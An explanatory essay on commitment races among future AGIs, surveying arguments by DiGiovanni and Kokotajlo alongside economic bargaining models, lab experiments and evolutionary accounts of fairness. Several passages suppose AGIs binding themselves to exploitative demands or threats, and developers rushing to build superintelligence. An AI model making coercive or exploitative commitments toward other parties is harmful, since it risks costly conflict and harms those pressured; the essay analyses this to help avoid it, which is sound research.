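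DiGiovanni replies that even the Prisoner's Dilemma leaves room for bargaining. Suppose two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. Each submits a program that can read the other's. One player might submit a program that accepts only a biased coin toss, where 60% of the time it defects while the other cooperates, and otherwise both cooperate. The other player expects 1.2, barely better than mutual defection, and the program's owner expects 4.2. Mutual cooperation is an obvious outcome to agree on because the game is symmetrical. But a less symmetrical game can have several outcomes that each look fair, and in a commitment race the players lack common knowledge of each other when they choose their programs.

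DiGiovanni argues that bargaining, unlike perhaps factoring numbers, has no single best method for more capable agents to converge on, because other agents create the problem and the best method depends on who they are. In the invented populations above, an agent that learned well from experience would become fair in the first and exploitative in the second. Agents may also have to make these decisions before they are extremely capable, especially if they are racing. DiGiovanni adds that commitment races are unlike most problems a general intelligence will have faced, so skill at solving problems alone, or at cooperating towards a shared goal, may not carry over.

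Agreeing on a decision theory would not be enough either, because two agents can accept the same theory and still describe the situation differently, notice different evidence or use different shortcuts in their calculations. DiGiovanni draws on an argument by Sylvester Kollin about functional decision theory, which tells an agent to assume that anyone running the same procedure will make the same choice. Real agents can only approximate the ideal version of this theory, and they are very unlikely to use exactly the same approximations unless they are exact copies, in which case they have the same values and little to bargain over.

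A weaker link might still influence an agent's choice. Suppose an agent must demand either 5 or 8, and its counterpart will either make the same choice or take what is left. Demanding 5 always gets the agent 5. Demanding 8 gets it 8 if the counterpart yields, but −10 if the counterpart also demands 8. If the agent treats its choice as settling what a like-minded counterpart does, the fair demand of 5 is better whenever the chance of meeting such a counterpart is above one in six. The convergence argument can therefore give an agent a good reason to be fair even when it falls far short of guaranteeing that others will be. It gives no such reason to an agent that counts only the effects its choice causes.

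DiGiovanni questions another hope, that training or competition will favour agents who behave as if others can see their decisions. An agent does well if others observe it and change their behaviour to its benefit, but DiGiovanni thinks this does not show that it will do well by acting the same way when nobody has observed its commitment. For example, an AGI that often benefited from visible promises during training might now face a counterpart that knows nothing about them. If the AGI's values and beliefs favour a high demand, its history gives it no clear reason to be fair. It would need a reason to think that if it demands more, its counterpart will too.

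DiGiovanni gives "a pretty nontrivial credence" to the possibility that convergence will fail, citing the persistent disagreement among well-informed people about what counts as winning in decision-theory puzzles. He therefore advises only that developers should not train early AGIs to follow the Fair Policy without other safeguards. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, one advantage of safe Pareto improvements is that they do not require agents to agree on what is fair.

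### Will the others best-respond?

An agent would not need convergence if everyone who rejected the Fair Policy still adapted to it. DiGiovanni asks why the agent should be confident that they will adapt when it does not adapt to them. The agent holds to its standard because an agent that adapts can be exploited, and its opponents may have noticed this too. DiGiovanni worries that some opponents will make their demands unconditional because they expect many others to comply, though he does not claim that opponents will always copy the agent's reasoning.

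This assumption also cannot hold for everyone at once. An opponent of an agent that follows the Fair Policy also faces a party that will not change its standard. If the two sides hold to different standards and each expects the other to adapt, at least one of them is mistaken.

In one of DiGiovanni's examples, two developers, Alice and Bob, are racing to build superintelligent AI. If both rush, neither can align its AI and both get 0. If one rushes and the other goes slowly, the one who rushes wins 80% of the time. If both go slowly, each has an even chance of winning. Suppose winning is worth 1 and the winner shares nothing.

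| | Bob goes slowly | Bob rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice goes slowly** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.8 |
| **Alice rushes** | 0.8, 0.2 | 0, 0 |

Going slowly together seems fair, and both might promise that the winner will reward a rival who held back. But Alice may reason that Bob would rather have a 20% chance than none, and that she can convince him she won't slow down. With these payoffs, rushing is better for her if she thinks Bob is more than 40% likely to go slowly. Bob can reason the same way. The promised reward doesn't reliably change this, because the winner has no further incentive to keep the promise.

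The best-response assumption has some basis. Kokotajlo observes that an expert asked to explain rationality today would probably give a standard theory in which agents should respond to the incentives they face. AI systems built on such theories would adapt to any agent they could observe in time, whether fair or exploitative, so their presence encourages both fair and exploitative commitments.

### Two updateless agents play Chicken

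Some people argue that an updateless agent doesn't need to race. It can take its time, ignoring information that would reduce its bargaining power, and then do whatever a wiser version of its earlier self would have wanted to commit to. DiGiovanni accepts that this could prevent commitments that were foolish even by the agent's own standards at the time, but he sees two difficulties. First, responding to new information works well in most situations, so an agent may find it hard to stop when it needs to, and others may not believe that it will. Second, the agent has to work out afterwards what would have looked best beforehand.

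Even if an agent can do all this, it may meet another updateless agent. Neither lets its choice depend on the other's, so they are back in Chicken, with both moves made at once. Let *s* be a driver's prior probability that the other will swerve. With the payoffs from the original game, where a crash costs each driver 10, the expected payoffs are:

> going straight: *s* − 10(1 − *s*) = 11*s* − 10
>
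> swerving: −(1 − *s*) = *s* − 1

Going straight is better when *s* is above 90%. If both drivers start out 95% sure that the other will swerve, each expects 0.45 from going straight and −0.05 from swerving, so both go straight and crash. If both start out 80% sure, they both swerve. The result depends on their priors, and being updateless doesn't ensure that these priors are accurate or compatible.

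Discovering the mistake later doesn't help. A driver who has resolved to follow the policy that looked best beforehand will keep going even after seeing the other car coming straight on, when an ordinary driver would swerve. Soto calls the underlying beliefs "trapped priors", because the agent no longer lets what it learns change what it does. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* suggests that in complex environments updateless agents will probably do worse on average, both for this reason and because they fail to coordinate. It adds that superintelligences might not be able to avoid the problem, even though they can generally be expected to solve tasks that seem impossible to humans.

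Another participant in the discussion proposed that agents should be able to learn anything about each other without being harmed by it. In Chicken, two programs would first try to agree on a fair coin toss to decide who swerves. If that failed because one had committed to going straight, the other would go straight often enough to make the commitment unprofitable. The program facing the commitment might also be a simulation in the committing program's reasoning, in which case its refusal to swerve could prevent the commitment. Soto shared some of this intuition but replied that the outcome still depends on priors. The coin toss requires compatible ideas of what is fair, and the threat to go straight works only if the program being threatened responds to it.

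A more radical idea is for agents to choose their policies behind a veil of ignorance, as if they did not know which party they would turn out to be. They would all have to adopt the same veil first, which is another coordination problem. Even then, an aggressive policy may look best. Suppose an agent might turn out to be powerful or weak, and some powerful parties have unusual values that give them little to lose from conflict. Committing to act aggressively if it turns out to be one of these parties could be a good bet on average.

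## What do formal models of stubborn bargaining show?

The debate about commitment races has relied mostly on informal argument, but economists have built formal models of similar conflicts since the 1980s. In these models, each party tries to commit itself to demanding a share of something valuable, and economists work out what rational parties would do. The results depend heavily on how hard it is to back out of a commitment and who knows how hard it is.

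### Schelling on binding oneself

Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that a negotiator can gain by giving up freedom of choice. The idea became famous through *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which includes the essay as its second chapter. In one of his examples, quoted by Miettinen and Perea, union leaders stir up their members before a wage negotiation. If the members are angry enough, the leaders can't accept a low offer even if they want to. An employer who knows this has to choose between a higher wage and a strike.

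The employer can use the same tactic, for instance by promising its shareholders that it will hold wages down. If each side does this without knowing that the other has, there will be a strike that neither wanted. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) point out in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* that Schelling also recognised this danger.

They contrast Schelling's account with John Nash's 1953 model, in which two parties also make simultaneous demands under uncertainty but reach an efficient agreement. In Nash's model, the parties are unsure how much there is to divide, so each has a reason to ask for a little less. In Schelling's account, each party is unsure what the other has bound itself to, which can be a reason to ask for more.

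### When backing down has an unknown cost

Crawford (1982), in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*, turned Schelling's account into a model with two stages. Each party first demands a share. If the demands are incompatible, each party learns how much it would lose by backing down, but not how much the other would lose. Both then decide at the same time whether to stick to their demands or accept what the other's demand leaves them. If both stick, there is no deal.

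A simplified example shows why rational parties would take this risk. Suppose A and B can each demand 5 or 8 of 10 units. After a clash, each has a 20% chance of finding that backing down would hurt it too much, which binds it to its demand. Assume that both can see who is bound, that a free party gives way to a bound one, and that two free parties split evenly. The table gives the expected payoffs, with A's first.

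| | B demands 5 | B demands 8 |
|---|---|---|
| **A demands 5** | 5, 5 | 4.32, 5.28 |
| **A demands 8** | 5.28, 4.32 | 4.8, 4.8 |

If A demands 8 and B demands 5, there is a 16% chance that only A is bound, in which case A gets 8, and a 4% chance that both are bound and get nothing. Otherwise A gets 5, as it would have if it had demanded 5. A therefore does better on average by demanding 8, and this is also true if B demands 8. The same reasoning applies to B, so both demand 8, and each expects 4.8 units instead of the 5 it would have got if both had demanded 5.

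If the chance of being bound were 50%, A would expect only 4.5 from demanding 8 against a demand for 5, and the even split would be stable. Demanding 8 is better for A than demanding 5 only when that chance is below 37.5%. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) describes a surprising result of Crawford's that agrees with this. When backing down is unlikely to carry a high penalty, every equilibrium involves some risk of disagreement. (In an equilibrium, no party could do better by changing only its own strategy.) Weak commitments can therefore cause conflict because they seem fairly safe to attempt.

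In Crawford's own model, bargaining can also fail because each party knows only how much it would itself lose by backing down. A party that would lose little may still hold out in the hope that the other will give way, so the two can end up without a deal even though both would have lost little by conceding.

The danger largely disappears when everyone knows the costs from the start and each party can choose whether to incur them. According to Chlaß and Miettinen, models of this kind predict an efficient agreement, so commitments usually affect only who gets how much. In Miettinen and Perea's *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, for example, parties who take turns making offers agree immediately. This suggests that commitments do less damage when each side can see how firmly the other is bound before making a demand.

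### One attempt to take everything

Ellingsen and Miettinen (2007) removed the option of backing down. Their negotiators know how much there is to divide, know that both are rational, and can make an irrevocable commitment at a small cost. In the version published in 2008, each attempt to commit succeeds only with probability *q*, regardless of the demand or whether the other party's attempt succeeds. A party whose attempt fails can take whatever the other leaves.

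Suppose again that there are 10 units and that two free parties split them evenly. Each party chooses between staying flexible and attempting to bind itself to some demand. Committing to 5 or less never gives a party more than staying flexible. If the other side ends up free, a flexible party gets 5. If the other side is bound to a demand of 7, a flexible party gets 3, while a party bound to 5 gets nothing. Since the attempt itself also lowers a party's payoff, neither party will try to commit to 5 or less.

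That leaves demands above 5, and any two of these are incompatible. A party that attempts one might as well ask for all 10, because a demand for 10 is no more likely to collide than a demand for 6 and is worth more when it succeeds. With *q* at 0.8, and leaving out the small cost of the attempt, A's expected payoffs are:

| | B stays flexible | B attempts to take 10 |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays flexible** | 5 | 1 |
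| **A attempts to take 10** | 9 | 1.8 |

If both attempt to take everything, A gets 10 when only its own attempt succeeds, which happens 16% of the time, and 5 when both attempts fail, which happens 4% of the time. A's expected payoff is therefore 1.6 + 0.2 = 1.8, compared with 1 for staying flexible. Attempting to take everything is A's better choice whatever B does, and the same is true for B. With probability *q*², or 64%, both attempts succeed and the parties get nothing.

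If each party's commitment succeeds with probability *q*, each expects 5(1 − *q*²) units. When commitments succeed half the time, conflict occurs in 25% of cases and each party expects 3.75 units. When they succeed 95% of the time, conflict occurs in about 90% of cases and each party expects less than half a unit. More reliable commitments help a party whose opponent cannot commit, but they hurt both parties if both can. This is bad news if, as Kokotajlo suspects, AGIs will make firmer commitments than humans can.

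Perfectly reliable commitments create a different problem. If a party is certain that its opponent will try to take everything, it gains nothing by trying too. Since trying also lowers its payoff, it yields. This produces two equilibria in which one side gets everything, and a third in which each side tries to take everything so often that conflict is very likely. If trying lowers a party's payoff by 0.1 units, each party in the third equilibrium tries 98% of the time, and they clash about 96% of the time.

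These results rely on strong assumptions. Miettinen and Perea point out that the parties can attempt a commitment only before negotiations start. Dutta notes that a commitment's chance of holding has to be the same whatever a party demands. Asking for 10 beats asking for 6 because both commitments are equally likely to hold. In practice, a greedy commitment might be harder to keep, for example because a union's members would not strike for an absurd wage.

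When more than two parties bargain, the voting rule also matters. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* studies groups whose members can declare that they will reject any proposal giving them less than some threshold. The paper reports that a wasteful equilibrium always exists when agreement has to be unanimous, but every equilibrium is efficient when a majority is enough. A likely reason is that a majority can leave a stubborn member out. NATO admits new members only unanimously, so when Finland and Sweden applied to join, the Turkish president's public objections gave him leverage he would not have had under majority rule.

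### Holding out until the other side gives way

Many disputes last for some time, and either side can give in at any point. In *Tough negotiations*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014) model commitments that wear off at random and that a negotiator can renew. The result is a war of attrition, in which delay hurts both sides and each hopes the other will concede first.

Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, reach a similar result from a different assumption. Each bargainer has a small chance of being a stubborn type, who always demands a particular share and never accepts less, and is otherwise flexible. Neither side knows at first which type the other is. A flexible bargainer therefore imitates the stubborn type. If A reveals that it is flexible, B has every reason to keep pretending to be stubborn, so A's admission amounts to conceding.

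How long do they hold out? Let the total be 1, and let α_A and α_B be the shares that A and B demand, which add up to more than 1. A loses value from delay at a rate *r*_A. If A concedes now it gets 1 − α_B, so waiting a moment longer costs it *r*_A(1 − α_B) per unit of time. The benefit of waiting is that B may concede first. A then gets α_A instead of 1 − α_B, a gain of α_A + α_B − 1. If B concedes at a rate λ_B, A is indifferent between waiting and conceding when

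> λ_B(α_A + α_B − 1) = *r*_A(1 − α_B)

which gives

> λ_B = *r*_A(1 − α_B) / (α_A + α_B − 1)

B has to concede at exactly this rate, because A would wait if B conceded faster and give in at once if B conceded more slowly. The same formula with the labels swapped gives A's rate. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Levin, 2006), a set of notes on the model, derives the rates this way.

Suppose both parties demand 0.6 and each day of delay reduces the value of a settlement to each of them by 1%. Each then concedes at a rate of 0.01 × 0.4/0.2, or 2% a day. Since either may give in, half of all disputes end within about 17 days. In this symmetric case, neither party has a reason to concede with positive probability right at the start. A flexible party is willing to concede at any time, including immediately, so its expected payoff from the whole contest must equal the 0.4 it would get by conceding immediately.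 An even split would give it 0.5, so one fifth of the total is lost to delay.

If 5% of bargainers are stubborn, all the flexible ones will have conceded after about 150 days. Permanent disagreement happens only when both parties are stubborn, which happens in one dispute out of 400. Nearly all of the waste therefore comes from flexible parties pretending to be stubborn. Making stubborn bargainers rarer would not reduce the waste in this example, because the formula for the rate doesn't contain their share of the population.

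The outcome changes when one side demands more than the other. Suppose A asks for 0.5 and B for 0.6, with everything else as before. A now concedes at 5% a day and B at 4%. The longer neither concedes, the more likely each is to be stubborn, but A's reputation for stubbornness grows faster because a flexible A would have been more likely to give in by now. The two reputations must reach certainty at the same time, since a flexible party will not keep fighting an opponent it knows to be stubborn. B must therefore concede immediately about 45% of the time, so that its reputation starts higher when it holds out. If only one bargainer in 10,000 is stubborn, this rises to 84%.

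B expects 0.5 in this contest, exactly what it would get by accepting an even split, so it gains nothing by demanding more. A expects about 0.445. Delay cancels the gain from a higher demand, much as the lottery does in graduated refusal.

Abreu and Gul show that as stubborn types become very rare, the waste disappears except in special cases such as the symmetric one. If there are enough different stubborn types to imitate, the parties then divide the total according to their patience. Two equally patient parties split it evenly, but if A is twice as impatient as B, B gets two thirds. Levin notes that this division corresponds to the Nash bargaining solution.

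### What people do in the laboratory

Experiments support some of this. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015, *Bargaining and reputation*) tested Abreu and Gul's model by putting stubborn types into a bargaining game, and found that subjects imitated those types.

Chlaß and Miettinen tested commitments that nobody can revoke. They recruited 288 students in Jena, Germany, to divide 12 euros in pairs. Each student kept the role of proposer or responder for 16 rounds and met a new partner every time. Without an agreement, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder nothing. One third of the students played an ordinary ultimatum game. Another third played a version in which the responder could first announce a binding minimum, and the rest played one in which both sides could do so at the same time.

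Purely self-interested players should take almost everything when they have the advantage. In the ultimatum game, the proposer should keep all 12 euros. A responder who can commit should insist on 10, since the proposer gets 2 if there is no deal. A proposer gains nothing by committing, because it can wait to see the responder's minimum and then keep the rest.

The students were much less aggressive with commitments than this predicts. Responders who could commit asked for 6.4 euros on average, and none asked for 10. When both sides could commit, proposers also committed, and by the end nearly all commitments on either side were for 5 or 6 euros.

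| | Responder earns | Proposer earns | Chance of agreement compared with the ultimatum game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum game | €3.6 | €5.9 | – |
| Only the responder can commit | €5.9 | €5.7 | 21 percentage points higher |
| Both can commit | €6.0 | €6.1 | 26 percentage points higher |

Proposers earned about 40 cents more when both sides could commit than when only the responder could, but their earnings did not differ significantly from those in the ultimatum game in either case. Responders therefore gained mainly because fewer deals failed. Ellingsen and Miettinen's model predicts more failed deals when both sides can commit, but in this experiment a commitment was certain to hold and the parties could still bargain over anything left.

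A general dislike of unequal outcomes cannot fully explain these results. A responder who commits first has nearly the same incentives as a proposer in the ultimatum game, yet proposers became more demanding with practice and these responders hardly did. Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity may explain the difference, because people treat an opponent better if the opponent could have restricted their options further but didn't. People may also want both sides to have similar power over the outcome.

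The students had advantages that parties in a commitment race may lack. A clash cost them a few euros, they could learn over 16 rounds, and 6 euros each was an obvious point to agree on. A rival idea of fairness, dividing only the gains from agreement, would have given the proposer 7 euros and the responder 5, but with practice most pairs still made compatible demands. This is encouraging evidence that people can converge on a standard, but it comes from students at a single university.

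A 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues, which Chlaß and Miettinen review, gives less reason for optimism. Responders chose a minimum and a penalty for accepting less. Some knew the proposer's commitment before they chose, but this did not affect their own commitments. Proposers conceded more when the responder's penalty was high enough to make the commitment credible. Kokotajlo's consequentialists would have given way to a commitment once they knew of it. People may therefore race less than those consequentialists do, but they may also be slower to avoid a clash.

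### Applying the models to a rule against exploitation

An agent with a built-in rule against accepting less than half behaves exactly like a stubborn type that demands 0.5. In the example where B demands 0.6 and one bargainer in 20 is stubborn, a flexible A expects about 0.445 and an A that truly never yields expects about 0.434. The difference is small because most opponents who seem determined to get 0.6 are bluffing and will give in if A waits. A few agents with such a rule could also help others, since flexible agents would gain from imitating them.

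Exploitative agents benefit from imitation too. The mathematics distinguishes types only by how much they demand and how likely they are to be stubborn, so it applies in the same way to a type that demands 0.8 as to one that demands 0.5. In Abreu and Gul's model, greed is a weakness because a greedy party takes longer to build a reputation, but impatience is a weakness too. If A is twice as impatient as B, and A demands 0.5 while B demands 0.6, a flexible A has to concede immediately about two thirds of the time. A's demand for an even split is then too high. An agent that regards an even split as fair will call B's demand exploitation, but in the model B's larger share results from its patience.

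Other models also lead to different divisions. In *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, Dutta assumes that parties commit themselves by attaching a penalty to making concessions. When these penalties are very high, his model leads to Kalai's bargaining solution, which gives the parties gains in a fixed proportion and can differ from Nash's. Strategic reasoning about stubbornness therefore supports different standards under different assumptions, so it cannot settle which of two agents should give way when they disagree about fairness.

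The models are also of little help in understanding threats, because in most of them a failed negotiation simply leaves the parties without a deal. Levin describes a later model by Abreu and David Pearce in which the parties can take actions that affect each other while they bargain. As the chance that a party is stubborn shrinks to zero, the outcome approaches a version of Nash's solution in which each party chooses what it threatens to do if there is no agreement. A party that can do more damage while harming itself less may then get a larger share, which a rule against exploitation is meant to prevent.

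Abreu and Gul also take the number of stubborn agents as given and assume that everyone knows it, whereas in a commitment race agents choose whether to become stubborn and may disagree about how many others have. The population example had the same limitation. Abreu and Gul discuss a variant by Shinsuke Kambe that is somewhat closer to a commitment race, in which bargainers choose their demands freely and then may become unable to lower them. When they are very unlikely to become unable to do so, the outcome is again nearly efficient. But Kambe's bargainers can still watch each other hold out and concede at any time, which agents that bind themselves before they meet cannot do.

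Ellingsen and Miettinen's model resembles that situation more closely, and in it a self-interested agent has no reason to commit to a fair share. If the other side cannot see the commitment before making its own, committing to 5 units never yields more than staying flexible. It does yield more if the other side can see it in time. Suppose A has a reliable rule against accepting less than 5, B knows this, and B's attempts to commit succeed 80% of the time. If B stays flexible, it gets 5 units. If B tries to commit to taking everything, it gets 5 units in the 20% of cases where the attempt fails and nothing otherwise, an average of 1.

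## What favours fair agents over exploitative ones, and how strong is it?

An agent that insists on 5 of 10 units and an agent that insists on 8 can both argue that bargainers who can be pressured end up with less. A symmetry-breaker is a consideration that makes fair commitments work out better for the agent than exploitative ones, even though the reasoning for both has the same form. Kokotajlo and DiGiovanni both suspect that some exist. A few follow from the arithmetic of bargaining. Others depend on what the bargainers are like, so it helps to know why humans refuse unfair offers.

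### Fair demands fit together

Agents who insist on an even split of 10 never clash with one another, while agents who insist on 8 always do. A demand for 5 is also compatible with anyone willing to take 5 or less, whereas a demand for 8 is compatible only with those willing to take 2 or less. For this reason, DiGiovanni does not expect aggressive demands to be the norm.

The advantage is clearest for an agent that knows nothing about its counterpart. Suppose it thinks that the smallest share the counterpart will accept is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 10. A demand of *d* then succeeds with probability (10 − *d*)/10. If failure leaves the agent with nothing, it expects

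> *d*(10 − *d*)/10

This comes to 2.5 units for a demand of 5, 1.6 for a demand of 8 and 0.9 for a demand of 9. The even split is the best demand, even though the agent cares only about its own share.

A more confident agent, one that believes nobody will hold out for more than 2 units, should instead demand 8 and expect to get it every time. Agents in a commitment race act on early beliefs like this one, and some will avoid revising them. The fact that fair demands are compatible therefore restrains only agents that think they may meet firm opposition.

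Experience could correct a mistaken belief, since agents who clash too often do badly and others stop copying them. The philosopher Brian Skyrms studied fairness with models in which successful demands spread through a population. In a simple example, agents meet at random, each always demands 2, 5 or 8 units, and both get nothing if their demands add up to more than 10. The table gives the average payoff from each demand in two populations.

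| Demand | If everyone else demands 5 | If a quarter demand 2 and three quarters demand 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 8 | 0 | 2 |

A population in which everyone demands 5 is stable because a newcomer who demands anything else does worse. The unequal population is also stable. Its members average only 2 units because most encounters end in a clash, but a fair newcomer does even worse because it clashes with three quarters of the agents it meets. Fair agents do better than the others only if they make up more than a fifth of the population or can arrange to meet one another in more than a fifth of their encounters.

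*Egalitarianism and evolution* explains that evolutionary game theorists look for states that are especially stable or that populations reliably reach from many starting points. Fair division is only one of the stable states in this example, so which one a population reaches depends on its history. Agents that bind themselves before dealing with anyone have no shared history to draw on.

The example also treats the two sides as equals. *Will Equity Evolve?* analyses whether a disposition to divide things equally, ignoring strategic advantages, can be evolutionarily stable. Roughly, a disposition is evolutionarily stable if a population that has it can resist a few newcomers that don't. The disposition to divide equally is stable only when differences in power are small, and even then a disposition to use strategic advantages can also be stable. Fairness therefore has the least support between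 very unequal parties, where exploitation is likely to be easiest.

### Why people refuse unfair offers

People in experiments often give up money rather than accept an unfair share. Berninghaus, Korth and Napel (2007), in *Reciprocity*, report that proposers in the Ultimatum Game quite consistently offer 30% to 50% of the total, and that responders reject offers below 20%. Huck and Oechssler (1998), in *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach To Explaining Fair Allocations*, cite a calculation from three earlier studies in which 43% of proposers offered an even split and responders refused more than 52% of offers below a quarter of the total.

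At that rate, demanding 8 of 10 units would bring a proposer less than 4 on average. Refusing 38% of the time would be enough to make the demand worth less than an even split, so these responders refused more often than graduated refusal requires. Kokotajlo argues that exploitation becomes less attractive when many agents have such defences, because a bully who meets them wastes resources at best and will probably get into many nasty fights.

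It is less obvious why refusers are common. Each refusal leaves the responder with less money, so we might expect natural selection or simple learning to eliminate the habit.

Refusals may just be mistakes. If a responder who would accept 2 euros out of 10 refuses an offer of 1, the responder loses 1 euro and the proposer loses the 8 it could have had by offering 2. Selection acts more strongly against the mistake that loses more, so proposers who offer too little disappear faster than responders who refuse low offers. In several evolutionary models, this difference explains why offers are well above zero.

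Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, re-ran two of these models and found that their results came mainly from an assumption about mutation. Each mutation replaced the offer or minimum inherited from the parent with a random value between nothing and everything. These values averaged one half, so mutation kept pushing a selfish population towards fairness. When Akdeniz and van Veelen allowed only small changes from the parent's behaviour, offers and minimums fell considerably.

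Akdeniz and van Veelen also compared the models with how people behave. If people refuse offers only by mistake, the most common minimum they would accept should be zero, and higher minimums should be steadily rarer. In pooled data from eight studies that asked responders what they would accept, more people chose a minimum between a quarter and a half of the total than one below a quarter. Selfish players who merely made errors would accept an offer of nothing half the time, but in studies where responders reacted to actual offers, people accepted it significantly less often. Akdeniz and van Veelen conclude that the habit of refusing must also bring some benefit.

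### What an observer has to know

A habit of refusing low offers may benefit a responder because other people know about it. *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game* (Nowak, Page and Sigmund, 2000) models a population in which proposers sometimes learn what a responder has accepted before. Each individual has a usual offer and a minimum it will accept. A proposer who knows that a responder has accepted less than its usual offer lowers its offer to that amount. Responders who accept little avoid some refusals that would leave them with nothing, but they also attract lower offers.

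Akdeniz and van Veelen rebuilt this model so that a proposer knows the responder's minimum with a fixed probability. They also let proposers' willingness to meet a high minimum evolve. When proposers never know the minimum, offers stay low. As the probability of knowing rises, responders become more demanding. Uninformed proposers then have to offer more too, because they may be facing a responder who will refuse a low offer. A fairly modest advantage for known refusers can therefore improve the offers everyone receives.

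Sigmund, Hauert and Nowak (2001) similarly found in *Reward and punishment* that punishment and reward do not produce prosocial behaviour on their own, but that reputation can. This agrees with the game-theoretic point that an agent with a rule against giving in benefits from a fair commitment only if the other side learns of the commitment in time.

Reputation does not specifically reward fairness, however. In Akdeniz and van Veelen's model, proposers keep most of the money when they never know the responder's minimum. When they always know it, responders have the advantage and can demand far more than half. If responders could also observe how far each proposer was willing to go, the advantage would swing back to proposers. In each case, the advantage comes from being visibly committed. Akdeniz and van Veelen think offers have not risen above half because proposers find it easier to commit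 than responders do, which makes the even split look more like a balance of power than a victory for fair agents.

Responders with high minimums want proposers to know them, while responders with low minimums would rather hide theirs. Akdeniz and van Veelen treat the visibility of minimums as fixed but suggest that it would probably evolve too. They cite evidence that people can use cues to predict who will refuse, even without a record of past behaviour, though only with some success.

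### Refusing among strangers

Huck and Oechssler describe an exception in which refusing unfair offers spreads even though nobody can tell who the refusers are. In their model, a proposer offers either an even split or a very small amount. Some individuals enjoy rejecting unfair offers, and others care only about money. Proposers know how many of each type are in the group but not which type they face. Types that earn more become more common.

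Suppose each member of a group of six makes one offer to every other member. At first, everyone offers 1 unit and keeps 9, and nobody refuses. Each member earns 45 units from its own proposals and 5 from the others' proposals, or 50 in total. If one member then starts refusing, it loses the 5 units the others would have given it, so its total falls to 45. The other five each lose the 9 units they would have kept from their proposals to it, so their totals fall to 41. The refuser earns less than before but more than everyone else, so its type spreads.

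This works because every member except the refuser has to face its refusals. Avoiding them is worth 9 units to the refuser, but it loses 1 unit by refusing each of the other members. In a group of 10 the two amounts are equal, and in a larger group the refuser falls behind. Huck and Oechssler derive the general limit on group size, which in units of this example is 10 divided by the amount offered. If exploiters offer 0.1, refusal spreads in groups of fewer than 100, but if they offer 2, it spreads only in groups of fewer than five. An exploiter who leaves its victims a little more can therefore prevent much of the resistance.

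Once roughly a majority of a small group refuse unfair offers, proposers switch to even splits and everyone earns 50 again. Larger groups can settle in either state, some fair and others made up entirely of people who make and accept unfair offers.

The mechanism rewards individuals for doing better than their neighbours, even if they do worse than they would have done by giving in. An expected-value maximiser that wants as many units as possible would not benefit from this unless it valued its relative position or competed in an environment where relative position determined who survived.

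Deterring unfair offers can also gradually reduce the number of individuals who would refuse them. Huck and Oechssler considered what would happen if evolution acted directly on fixed behaviour, without letting proposers respond rationally to the mix of types around them. When everyone makes fair offers, individuals who would accept an unfair one suffer no disadvantage, so they can accumulate until greedy proposers do well again. In this version, unfair offers prevail almost all the time.

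### Emotions as commitments

People rarely announce a refusal policy or calculate how often to refuse, but economists have suggested that emotions partly serve the same purpose. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, gives the example of blushing. A blush may expose a lie and cause great embarrassment, but being known to blush can be a great advantage where people need to trust one another. Frank models the preferences people would have if those preferences developed to solve problems like this, where people have to commit to actions that will later look unattractive.

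Anger could serve the same purpose for refusals. An angry person may reject a bad offer or retaliate against a bully even when doing so no longer brings any benefit. If others can see the anger in time, they have a reason to make a better offer. *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* (Reed and DeScioli, 2017) traces this theory from its origins in the game theory of credible threats and promises, through evolutionary biology and psychology, to current experiments.

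It also fits some details of human behaviour that a simple dislike of inequality does not. Akdeniz and van Veelen cite a 1995 study by Blount, who found that refusal rates depend on whether a person or a computer made the offer. Falk and colleagues found in 2003 that refusal rates also depend on what else the proposer could have offered. Responders therefore care how an unfair offer came about, whereas consequentialists in Kokotajlo's narrow sense do not.

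Emotions can support exploitation just as well. They can make threats credible, as the economist Jack Hirshleifer argued in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises*, and threats can be aggressive as well as defensive. A bully with a reputation for uncontrollable rage may get more than a calm one. *Credible Threats* (2025) presents a theory in which communicated threats affect behaviour through beliefs and emotions, sometimes dramatically where standard analysis predicts no effect. It mentions Vladimir Putin's references to nuclear weapons and Donald Trump's claim to have stopped wars by threatening tariffs. Such threats don't become less effective just because the person making them wants more than a fair share.

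Fair agents might have an advantage because people get angrier about being treated unfairly than about failing to exploit somebody else. The refusal data are consistent with this, since responders mostly reject low offers and accept even ones. But this is a fact about human psychology, and other kinds of agents may not share it.

### Do agents start out as consequentialists?

Kokotajlo thinks human psychology is less of a special case than it may appear. He argues that realistic agents, biological or artificial, will not start out as consequentialists unless someone specifically builds them that way. Evolution or learning will usually have given them defences against exploitation, and some of these may become part of how they think. Exploiters would then find fewer agents who give in.

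He adds that agents who understand commitment races have reason to stop being consequentialists. He calls consequentialism "a repulsor state, not an attractor state". An agent that sees how others will exploit its willingness to respond to threats will want to change, and once it has changed, it has less reason to change back.

This explains why agents would leave consequentialism, but not whether they would become fair or exploitative. An agent can escape the problem by committing either to refuse unfair demands or to make them. If it expects most others to be slow to leave consequentialism, the exploitative commitment may be more profitable. The pressure to leave therefore favours fairness only when agents already expect to meet many refusers.

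Kokotajlo gives reasons why AGIs might still start out as consequentialists. Even if developers do not build them on standard theories of rational choice, young AI systems might pick up these theories from their surroundings, much as people do. Consequentialism also works well for an agent acting alone, and in many situations with other agents. By the time an AGI can rewrite itself into something more sophisticated, it may already be thinking about commitment races and caught up in them.

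### Joining forces against exploiters

Kokotajlo also suggests that other agents might join forces against an exploiter, perhaps even before it has done anything. Suppose an exploiter takes 3 units more than its fair share from each of 20 parties, and stopping it would take 20 units. If the victims split this equally, each would give up 1 unit to save 3. An agent that expects this response has much less reason to become an exploiter.

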